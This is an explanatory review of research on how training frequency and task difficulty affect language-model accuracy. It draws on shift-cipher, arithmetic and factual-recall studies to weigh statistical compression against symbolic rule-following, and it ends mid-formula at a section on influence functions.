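# Training frequency and task difficulty in language models, and what they show about statistical compression and symbolic reasoning

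## The claim, and the two accounts of language models it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can translate, write computer programs and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about what the network has learned when it solves a problem correctly. It may have learned rules that it can apply to both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Or it may hold a compressed statistical record of its training text, which works well only where people have written a lot. Some of the evidence comes from pairs of tasks that are equally hard but differ in how common they are.

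Shift ciphers give one such pair. The writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "fdw" with a shift of 3 and "ecv" with a shift of 2. The reader counts back by the same number. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested both shifts on GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of that year, telling it which shift to undo and showing it an example. GPT-4 recovered the original sentence 76% of the time with shift 3 and 2% of the time with shift 2. Counting back two places is, if anything, less work than counting back three, but shift 3 is more common on the web. Julius Caesar used it, and writers on codes have followed him ever since.

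The contrast suggests a general claim, that a language model's accuracy rises with task frequency when difficulty is held equal. Task difficulty means the amount of work a correct procedure must do, usually counted in steps, regardless of how common the task is. Task frequency means how often examples of a task, or of one variant of it, appear in the training text. Shifts 2 and 3 are matched variants, which are two versions of a task that need the same procedure but differ in frequency.

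### How the models come to be

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training means running the model on real text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

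Most of the training text comes from the web, including computer code. The model's training distribution is how often each kind of item occurs in this text. It determines two quantities that are easily confused: task frequency and output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. The number 30 appears in ordinary writing much more often than 29, so the correct answer is more probable when a model must count thirty letters than when it must count twenty-nine, though the counting is practically the same.

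Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. McCoy and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis, arguing that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training and probably does more to shape the result. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less clearly so for reasoning models, a type that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their developers typically add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The method suits mathematics and programming because a checker can score the attempts, for example by running the code. Developers also choose the mix of problems, so how often a task appears in training no longer depends only on the web.

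Reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before they answer. The technique started in 2022 as a way of wording requests, when users found that models did better on logic and arithmetic if the request included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do a long calculation in small pieces. GPT-4 had no such help in the cipher test, where it had to give the decoded sentence directly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments that give reason to doubt that the written steps reflect what goes on inside the network. In one, strings of dots worked about as well as legible steps.

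### Prediction as compression

"Compression" has an exact meaning here, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. If a sender and a receiver share a model that assigns probabilities to the next token, the best code they can build on it uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token of probability $p$. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. The bits add up along a text, so a message of four tokens to which the model gives probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 takes 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits.

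Arithmetic coding needs at most two bits more than this ideal for the entire message. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and so on. After the four tokens above, the remaining interval has width 1/128, and about 7 bits are enough to specify a point inside it. The receiver runs the same model and repeats the divisions to recover the text exactly.

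Averaged over real text, the code length is the cross-entropy between the text's true distribution $\rho$ and the model's estimate $\hat\rho$:

$$H(\rho,\hat\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_i -\log_2 \hat\rho(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

This is also the loss that training reduces. A model with lower prediction loss on a text can therefore store that text in fewer bits, a point that *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) likewise traces to Shannon. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the equivalence to work. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as a compressor. It shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, where the common program gzip managed 32.3%. It also beat the specialised formats on images (48.0%, against 58.5% for PNG) and on recorded speech (21.0%, against 30.3% for FLAC), although its training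 text consisted mainly of books and web pages. (The paper's abstract gives the model better figures still, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

A store of remembered sentences would be little help in compressing the photographs in that experiment, so the model must be using regularities in the few kilobytes in front of it. The phrase "compressed record of text" should therefore not suggest a lookup table. The percentages also leave out the size of the model. With its parameters counted, the "compressed" gigabyte is about 140 times larger than the original, so the model saves space only when it is used to compress an enormous quantity of text.

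Frequency should matter to a system built this way. If the model could save 5 bits on every worked example of a certain cipher, learning the cipher would save 5,000 bits with a thousand examples in the training text, but only 50 bits with ten. Training therefore pushes much harder towards the first saving. The formula doesn't specify how the model achieves its short code. The model could remember fragments, or learn a single procedure that covers all twenty-five shifts and saves bits on every one. Every language model compresses, including any that has acquired rules. The account in dispute adds that the regularities a model learns stay tied to the familiar items it learned them from.

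### What would count as a rule

The rival account takes its definition of reasoning from an older research programme in computer science and psychology. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) described a physical symbol system. It contains symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions made by arranging symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the system can then carry out. What a given symbol stands for is arbitrary. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", which they presented as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false.

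In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* sharpened the idea into two conditions. Complex representations must be made of parts, with a meaning that depends on the parts and their arrangement, and the processes that operate on these representations must depend on that structure. Their example is the inference from "P and Q" to "P". A symbolic machine makes this inference with one operation, which applies to any expression of the right form, however long or strange P and Q are. They contrasted this with a simple network that has one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a link between them. That link doesn't help the network infer "C" from "C and D". The network has to learn another link from further experience, and Fodor and Pylyshyn called all learning of this type "frequency-sensitive".

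On their view, the sign of a symbolic system is systematicity, which means that having some abilities guarantees having certain related ones. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a traveller with a phrase book can learn either line without the other. Symbolic reasoning in this sense applies rules to variables, so the same rule works whatever values the variables take. In the cipher, the variable is the size of the shift. Someone who can decode shift 3 by counting back through the alphabet can immediately decode shift 2 the same way. GPT-4's scores look much more like the traveller's knowledge, where success on one item does not guarantee success on another.

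Fodor and Pylyshyn also insisted that the structure of the symbols must cause the behaviour. A system that contains structured expressions but gets its answers some other way does not qualify. Two systems can therefore have identical test scores when only one of them meets this requirement, so scores alone are not enough to show whether a system meets it.

### Three strengths of the claim

People draw several conclusions from results like the cipher one. The most modest is that the model is more accurate on the more common of two matched variants, which is the frequency effect itself. A bolder conclusion is that frequency matters more than difficulty. The boldest is that the model has no rules and only retrieves and blends what it has read.

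A matched pair cannot support the bolder conclusion, because an experiment that holds difficulty fixed does not show how much difficulty matters. The experiment would have to vary both frequency and difficulty, and there is no agreed way to compare "a hundred times rarer" with "four steps longer". An experimenter can make frequency appear to matter more by testing a wide enough range of frequencies and a narrow enough range of difficulties, or make difficulty appear to matter more by doing the reverse.

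As for the absence of rules, it does not follow from the frequency effect, because a system that applies a rule imperfectly will show frequency effects too. McCoy and colleagues give the reason in terms of Bayes' rule. The best guess at an output is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

If the decoder is certain of the rule, only one output fits the input and the second factor has no effect. If it is slightly uncertain, several outputs fit to some degree, and the second factor favors the more probable text. For example, suppose a person decodes letter by letter, knows that he gets one letter in twenty wrong, and arrives at "quern", a hand mill for grain. The word may be "quern", or it may be "queen" with an error in the fourth letter. If his errors are spread evenly over the other twenty-five letters, "quern" explains his result about 475 times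 better than "queen" does. But if "queen" is more than 475 times as common in the texts he deals with, he should write "queen". He will then get rare words wrong and common ones right, even though he follows the rule throughout. This is called noisy reasoning, which means applying a rule step by step with some chance of error at each step.

The "queen" mechanism cannot explain the gap between shifts 2 and 3 by itself, since the correct answers were the same hundred sentences in both conditions. GPT-4 must also have been worse at undoing shift 2. This is evidence that GPT-4, when answering directly, did not run one reliable procedure with the shift as a variable, though it covers only one model, one task and one way of asking. McCoy and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they explicitly decline to argue that the models cannot do them.

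Fodor and Pylyshyn give two further reasons for caution. First, they separated what a person knows from what the person manages on a given occasion. Speakers who lose their way in a convoluted sentence often recover it with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the problem was memory rather than grammar. A defender of rules in language models can argue the same way, but the argument is an empty excuse unless the defender says in advance which aids should restore performance. Second, they granted that a network which learns from statistics can implement a symbolic system. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report something close to this in Llama3-70B, an openly available model. In their account, early parts of the network convert tokens into abstract variables, middle parts continue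 the pattern over those variables, and late parts turn the predicted variable back into a token. Their tests concerned the induction of abstract patterns, not ciphers, but a single case of this type is enough to show that "no rules" does not follow from "trained on text statistics".

### The main parties

McCoy and colleagues, among them the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, hold that next-word prediction affects whatever a model later does, including mathematics. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University comes closer to denying that models use rules at all. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that these models work but worries that they may reach right answers for the wrong reasons, which would make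 them hard to trust where nobody can check the result. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus represents the older view that human-like abstraction requires symbolic mechanisms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) cites his 2001 work for this view. Taylor Webb of Princeton, a co-author of that paper and of the Llama study, agrees that such mechanisms matter but argues that ordinary networks develop them when their training data is varied enough. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and he attributes some of the best-known negative results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

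## The same ciphers with the steps written out

GPT-4 scored 2% on shift 2 when it answered directly, perhaps more because it had no space to write out the steps than because it lacked a rule. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had the model decode letter by letter at all twenty-five shifts and also varied the probability of the answer.

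Shift ciphers can separate the effects of frequency and difficulty because a shift of 13 is both the hardest and by far the most common on the web. It is the hardest because it moves each letter as far as possible from where it started, and it is common because internet forums use it, under the name rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Most other ways of making a task rarer also make it harder. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) describes rare versions of arithmetic and counting problems that have more digits, numbers in base 2 or longer lists. It pools the versions of each task, so a drop in accuracy on the pool could come from rarity or from the added difficulty.

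### The words and the prompts

Each test item was a seven-letter string made of a three-letter token and a four-letter token, so every answer had the same length in tokens. Prabhakar and colleagues used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to measure how probable each string was after the words "The word is", then sorted the strings into five bins by probability. The most probable bin held words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable held nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". With 100 strings per bin and 25 shifts, there were 12,500 messages to decode for each version of the prompt. They mainly tested GPT-4, and used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as checks.

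The researchers worded the request in four ways:

- The standard prompt named the shift, gave one solved example and asked for the answer.
- The text prompt worked through its example with one line per letter ("f" becomes "s", "g" becomes "t") and asked for the same layout.
- The maths prompt turned each letter into a number from 0 to 25 using a printed table, subtracted the shift, took the remainder modulo 26 and turned the result back into a letter.
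- The number prompt kept the subtraction but dropped the letters, so the model received a list of numbers and returned another list.

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly at most shifts. The text prompt raised its average accuracy to 32%, and the number prompt made it nearly perfect. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has the core abilities needed for decoding. If writing out the steps had led GPT-4 to apply them as a fixed rule, it would have decoded perfectly with the text prompt.

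The contrast between 32% and near-perfect accuracy slightly overstates the case, because the number prompt supplies a formula, while the text prompt only tells the model to shift backwards and leaves it to work out how to move through the alphabet. With the formula, subtracting 12 is one operation, just like subtracting 2. The numbers are also already separated, while a single token of the encoded word may contain several letters. The maths prompt is a fairer comparison with the number prompt because both include the formula. GPT-4 did better with the maths prompt than with the text prompt, but it still made many errors and its accuracy still jumped at shift 13. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from converting letters to positions and back, and perhaps from the fact that the answer may be a word. A list such as 18, 19, 0, 24 is about as likely as any other list, so the model has no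 familiar answer to produce instead of the correct one.

### Four predicted curves

Prabhakar and colleagues predicted how a graph of accuracy against shift would look if the model worked in each of four ways. Symbolic reasoning would give a flat line at 100%, because an exact rule works equally well at every shift. Memorization would give a line that follows the frequency of each shift in web text, with a tall spike at 13. Probabilistic reasoning, in which the model favors outputs that are likely as text, would give higher accuracy at every shift when the answer is "mariner" than when it is "xcbrouw".

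Noisy reasoning gives a slope. Suppose that decoding one letter at shift $n$ takes $n$ steps back through the alphabet, and that each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Seven letters then take $7n$ steps, and the chance of getting the whole word right is $p^{7n}$. A model that can also go forwards has a shorter route at the large shifts, because 25 places back is the same as 1 place forward. Its chance of success is

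$$p^{\,7\min(n,\,26-n)}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the two versions give these accuracies:

| Shift | Backwards only | Shorter direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 12 | 43% | 43% |
| 13 | 40% | 40% |
| 14 | 37% | 43% |
| 20 | 24% | 66% |
| 25 | 17% | 93% |

A small error rate per step adds up to a large chance of error over 84 or 91 steps. The second column is lowest at shift 13, where memorization would give the highest value. The four processes can also combine, so a model might follow a noisy curve and still show a spike and a gap.

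### What the models did

GPT-4 showed this mixture. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13 and recovered between 20 and 25. It also decoded likely words much more accurately than unlikely ones. At shift 13, it decoded 70% of the strings in the top probability bin and 26% of those in the bottom bin. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Noise alone cannot produce these numbers. The two-way curve matches GPT-4's average of 32% only if each step succeeds about 97% of the time, and accuracy at shift 13 would then be only 6%. The actual accuracy was four times that, even on the nonsense strings.

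The spike at shift 13 may not be entirely due to memory, because moving 13 places back or 13 places forward leads to the same letter. At shifts 20 to 23, many of the letters in GPT-4's written steps came from moving the right distance in the wrong direction. For shift 20, for example, it sometimes went 6 places back instead of 6 forward. The same mistake at shift 13 still gives the correct letter, so shift 13 would have some advantage over 12 and 14 even if it had never been used on forums. This symmetry can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better on shift 3 than on shift 2 when it answered directly, so frequency must still explain some of the pattern.

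Another doubt is whether the slope comes from counting. GPT-4 wrote one line per letter whatever the shift, so any counting through the alphabet happened inside the network while it produced a single letter. A network that had only stored associations between letters, stronger for letters close together in the alphabet, would also do best at small shifts. The mistakes in direction could come from counting the wrong way, but they could also come from stored letter pairs that don't record which letter comes first. Accuracy scores can show that performance depends on distance in the alphabet without showing that the model counts in steps.

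Prabhakar and colleagues tested the mixture with a logistic regression, a statistical model that relates the odds of a correct answer to several predictors at once:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 I+\beta_2 O+\beta_3 F+\beta_4 n+\beta_5\min(n,26-n)$$

Here $I$ is the log probability of the encoded text, $O$ that of the correct answer, $F$ the frequency of the shift in web text, and $n$ the shift. The last term is the number of steps in the shorter direction. All the predictors except $I$ were statistically significant ($p < 10^{-15}$), which supports a role for all three of probability, memory and noise.

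The paper does not report the coefficients, so the regression does not show whether frequency matters more than difficulty. A tiny $p$-value shows that an effect is unlikely to be zero, and with 12,500 answers even a modest effect can produce one. The frequency predictor also has only twenty-five values, one of which is much larger than the rest, so it nearly reduces to an indicator of whether the shift is 13.

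The frequencies come from C4, a public collection of web text used as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a more direct approach, applied to small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The experimenter presents random letters as a shift cipher and asks the model for the shift. Random letters fit every shift equally well, so any consistent preference in the answers must come from the model's expectations.

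### When the steps and the answer disagree

The written steps allow a closer look at where the errors arise. Prabhakar and colleagues joined up the letters from GPT-4's steps and compared the result with the final answer it gave below them. For shifts 4 and 13 they counted how often each was correct, out of 100 strings:

| Shift and strings | Steps right | Answer right | Wrong steps, right answer | Right steps, wrong answer |
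|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, unlikely | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, likely | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, unlikely | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

GPT-4's final answer often differed from the letters it had just written. If its steps spelled S, T, A, Z, it might answer "stay". This corrects an error if the message was "stay" but introduces one if it was "staz". GPT-4 made many more such corrections on likely words and introduced more errors on unlikely ones. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, seems to have done the same thing. The message "udnler coptzh" at shift 3 decodes to "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o answered "ranker zlmqwe", decoding the second nonsense word correctly but turning the first into an English word.

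At shift 13, GPT-4 got 19 nonsense strings right after getting the steps wrong. At shift 4 this happened once. A preference for likely words cannot explain these 19 answers, because strings like "xcbrouw" are not likely words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has two routes to the answer at shift 13, one through the written steps and one straight from the encoded text, but only the first at shift 4. They call the direct route memorization. GPT-4 must have learned which letter stands for which rather than whole messages, since hardly anyone has posted these strings in rot-13. It could then apply that substitution to strings it had never seen. In the terms of the dispute over rules, this is a rule that works for any letter but only for a fixed shift, so it has a variable for the letter and not for the shift.

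The steps were right less often at shift 13 than at shift 4, as the noisy account predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. A noise rate that gives the 23.5% average at shift 4 would give less than 1% at shift 13, where the actual figure was 16%. Either memory also helped with the individual letters, or errors do not build up with distance the way the simple formula assumes.

The paper reports that final answers were usually less accurate than the steps, but in three of the four groups counted here the answers were more accurate. Both may be correct, because the paper's statement covers all twenty-five shifts and these counts cover only two. On a conference poster, Prabhakar and colleagues add that the individual steps are usually right, which fits the table better. If 16% of seven-letter chains are entirely correct and errors are independent, GPT-4 gets about 77% of single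 letters right.

Prabhakar and colleagues also checked whether the content of the steps mattered. They told GPT-4 to follow the same procedure but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and in one version they asked it to think of the letter without writing it down. Accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt, and many of the answers were words that suited the topic, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript". The extra tokens alone did not help, so GPT-4 needed to write out the letters. Other researchers have made meaningless filler work, but only after training a model to use it.

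By contrast, GPT-4 did about as well when the worked example contained errors. In one case the example had random letters in place of the right ones, and in another it used shift 14 while the instructions described shift 13. GPT-4 apparently picked up the layout from the example and had already learned how to shift letters.

GPT-4 therefore falls somewhere between the two accounts, as Prabhakar and colleagues conclude. When it wrote out the steps, it had some success at shifts where it had none before, so it was not limited to the ciphers it knew best. But its success depended on the shift and the word, and neither would matter if it were applying an exact rule.

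### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 was prompted to write out its steps. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had learned to do so through reinforcement learning, which might have weakened the effects of training on next-word prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving the preview version some of the tasks they had given earlier models.

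Output probability still affected o1's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. o1 also did better on likely answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped articles with the words before them, though it often beat the older models by a wide margin. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour probable text when it generates its hidden chain of thought, as it does elsewhere, or that it may consider several lines of reasoning and choose the one that ends in a more plausible answer.

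McCoy and colleagues tested o1 on a common and a rare variant of five tasks: decoding shift ciphers, encoding into Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a linear function and sorting words. It scored about the same on both variants of every task, whereas each of the earlier models had shown a large gap on at least some of them. For acronyms, o1 got 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second.

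Scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear (a ceiling effect), so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting test, every word began with "i", so o1 had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the new cipher test, they used less likely sentences. o1 had scored about the same with shift 12 and shift 13 on the most likely sentences, but on these it did better with shift 13.

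The sorting result is clearer evidence of a frequency effect than the cipher result, because reversing the order hardly changes the work. Shifting letters in the wrong direction still gives the right answer at shift 13 but not at shift 12, so some of the gap on ciphers may have a cause other than frequency. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, which could do one variant and almost entirely failed at another, o1 could do both variants of each task, though it was less accurate on the rare one when the material was difficult.

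### Token counts as a measure of difficulty

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported how many tokens it contained. This let McCoy and colleagues use the token count as a second measure of difficulty. Unlike accuracy, it isn't capped at 100%, so it can still vary when the model gets nearly everything right. Psychologists use response times in a similar way.

By this measure, some of the frequency effect remained. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare variant than for the common one, though its accuracy on the two was almost identical. On Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, the token counts hardly differed. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

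A longer chain is evidence that the model treats two variants differently, but there can be good reasons for this. A careful person who decodes a message and gets a string of unrelated words would be right to suspect a slip and check the work, since most messages make sense. The extra tokens for unlikely answers could come from similar checking. This explanation works less well for acronyms, because taking the second letter of each word gives no obvious cause for suspicion. There the extra length suggests that o1 uses a practised shortcut for the common variant and spells out the steps for the rare one. A rule with a variable for the letter position would work the same way for both. Nobody outside OpenAI could check what the extra tokens contained, because the chains were hidden.

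### What a ceiling hides

In the regression formula used for GPT-4, the same sensitivity to frequency produces a smaller accuracy gap when scores are near 100%. Suppose a shift's rarity lowers the log odds of a correct answer by 1. An accuracy of 73% on the common shift then falls to 50% on the rare one, a gap that any experiment of reasonable size would find, but an accuracy of 99.6% falls only to 99%. Equal scores near 100% are therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped being sensitive to frequency.

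Even a tenfold difference in error rates may not show up in test scores. A model that fails on one in a thousand common items and one in a hundred rare ones will get a perfect score on a hundred of each about a third of the time. Longer problems make the difference easier to see. A model with 99.99% accuracy per letter decodes a 1,000-letter message without error 90% of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy does so 37% of the time. On seven-letter words, the same two models would score 99.9% and 99.3%.

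The weakest results have the opposite problem. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, so those scores could not reveal any effect of distance. The effect became visible only when writing out the steps raised accuracy to the middle of the range. A model's accuracy therefore affects which influences an experimenter can detect, and comparing an old model near zero with a new one near 100% reveals little about how either works.

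Reasoning models fell well below the ceiling on longer texts in *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The messages averaged 134 characters, and a decoded message counted as correct only if every character matched. The models also had to work out the cipher from three examples, so the task differs from decoding with a known shift. On rot-13, o1 scored 60% and DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, scored 73%. These scores imply high accuracy per character, since decoding 60% of messages correctly means getting about 99.6% of characters right if errors are independent.

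Li and colleagues also tested Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet so that "a" becomes "z". It is presumably less common online than rot-13, and ordinary chat models did much worse on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% on rot-13 and under 1% on Atbash, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 38% and 3%. o1 did better on Atbash, by 79% to 60%, but DeepSeek-R1 still did better on rot-13, by 73% to 59%. The two ciphers differ in more than frequency, so comparing them does not isolate its effect, but o1's scores at least show that models do not always do better on the more familiar cipher.

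Instructions can also help with the rarer shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating instructions that set out a general strategy for a task. On shift ciphers, the method helped more at uncommon shifts than at 1, 3 and 13, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when counting back runs past "a". It also improved the scores of two weaker reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting. If better instructions close part of the gap, part of the difficulty with rare shifts comes from failing to use a procedure that the model can follow. However, the uncommon shifts also had more room for improvement, and the gains were uneven. At shift 10, Llama 3.1 improved but GPT-4o got worse. The reasoning models in these tests date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how large the gap would be in the much stronger systems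 of late 2026.

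## Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In the cipher studies, researchers could only estimate how common each shift was in GPT-4's training text. For arithmetic, other researchers could count directly because the research group EleutherAI openly released both its models and their training text, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on it.

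They mainly tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, along with two smaller GPT-Neo models. The questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?" and usually followed a few solved examples. Two tasks covered addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99. Two more replaced the operation with "#", so the model had to infer from the examples whether to add or multiply. The other seven involved converting units of time, such as hours to minutes.

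The researchers counted every integer of up to six digits, and also how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other. They then sorted the problems by these counts and subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth. The table gives this gap for GPT-J in percentage points, using three different counts:

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap, one number | Gap, both numbers | Gap, number and answer |
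|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4% | 64.1 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9% | 17.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 |

Even the rarest of these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on common and rare numbers. They also report that the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers tends to widen with more examples in the prompt. It did for several of the time conversions, but for plain addition it narrowed from 29 points to 18.

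### Frequent numbers are often easy numbers

The 69-point gap can't be attributed to frequency alone, because the problems with common and rare numbers are not matched for difficulty. The most frequent tenth of the numbers below 100 contains only ten numbers, and in ordinary text these are mostly single digits and round numbers. Multiplying by 2 or 10 takes less work than multiplying by 87, regardless of how often each number appears.

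In an earlier version of the study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), the second number ran only from 1 to 50, and GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right when given two examples. Accuracy fell to 25.5% when the range was extended to 0–99. If the set-ups were otherwise the same, GPT-J got only about 15% of the added problems right. Nearly all of the added numbers are larger than the original ones, and they are generally rarer too, so the drop fits either explanation.

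Neighbouring numbers make a better comparison because they are nearly the same size. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate on problems with 24 than on problems with 23, the less frequent number. However, the last digit is also easier to guess for multiples of 24, which are always even, than for multiples of 23, which can end in any digit. A regression like the one for the ciphers, with each number's frequency, size and factors as predictors, would help to separate these influences.

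Razeghi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. To check whether GPT-J was only repeating multiplications it had memorised, they removed the combinations of numbers with average accuracy above 85%. Accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on frequency. This rules out a simple lookup of whole equations as the full explanation, but it does not control for the difference in difficulty between problems with common and rare numbers. The check may also have removed problems that GPT-J solved reliably by calculation, since we can't tell from a high score how the model got its answers.

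The conversion from decades to years behaved differently from the other tasks, because it only requires putting a zero at the end of the number. With two examples, GPT-J scored 76.5% and had a gap of 47 points between common and rare combinations of number and unit. With eight examples, it scored 99.6% and the gap was zero. This could mean GPT-J had learned a rule that works for any number, though a score so close to 100% would also hide most of any remaining gap.

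Alternatively, GPT-J may be able to multiply but represent rarer numbers less well. Razeghi and colleagues reply that recognising numbers is part of numerical reasoning, and they doubt that a model would fail to recognise a number it had encountered millions of times. Their reply settles whether GPT-J is good at arithmetic, but not whether it has a rule for multiplication, since a person who misreads a 3 as an 8 can add correctly and still get the wrong sum.

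### Facts, where there is nothing to calculate

Training frequency is the natural predictor of how well a model recalls facts. A model can't work out from the name "Dante" that he was born in Florence, so it has to have learned this from its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about ten thousand.

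Questions about obscure people might also be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest documents, but the people had the relevant text in front of them, so this mostly measured how easy the text was to read. In a stronger test, they deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had few. The documents were therefore a cause of the correct answers, which the arithmetic counts could not establish.

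Even factual knowledge is only partly tied to the wording in which the model learned it. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing, such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" for the footballer Pelé. Changing the name often changed whether the answer was right, though less often for small spelling differences than for aliases and abbreviations.

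For the ten models with public training text, the researchers could also separate how often the name in the question appeared from how often the person or thing appeared under any name. In Pythia-12B, another EleutherAI model, the total frequency still predicted accuracy on alternative names after they controlled for the frequency of the particular name. The partial correlation was 0.146, which accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation. This suggests that some of what a model learns about a person under one name carries over to another, but the evidence is correlational.

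Choosing training documents by word frequency also affects accuracy on broader tests. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ranked documents by how much each brought the word frequencies of the training text closer to those of seven benchmarks, mostly in elementary science and common sense. They kept between 20% and 100% of the documents, then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from each selection. In one of the two document collections, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose steadily as the match improved, while the average on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. However, documents that share a benchmark's words tend to share its subject, so the better models may have learned more relevant facts rather than just become more familiar with the words.

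### Which documents help with mathematics

Retraining a model without each document in turn would show exactly what its arithmetic depends on, but the cost would be enormous. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The estimated influence of a document $x$ on an answer is

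$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

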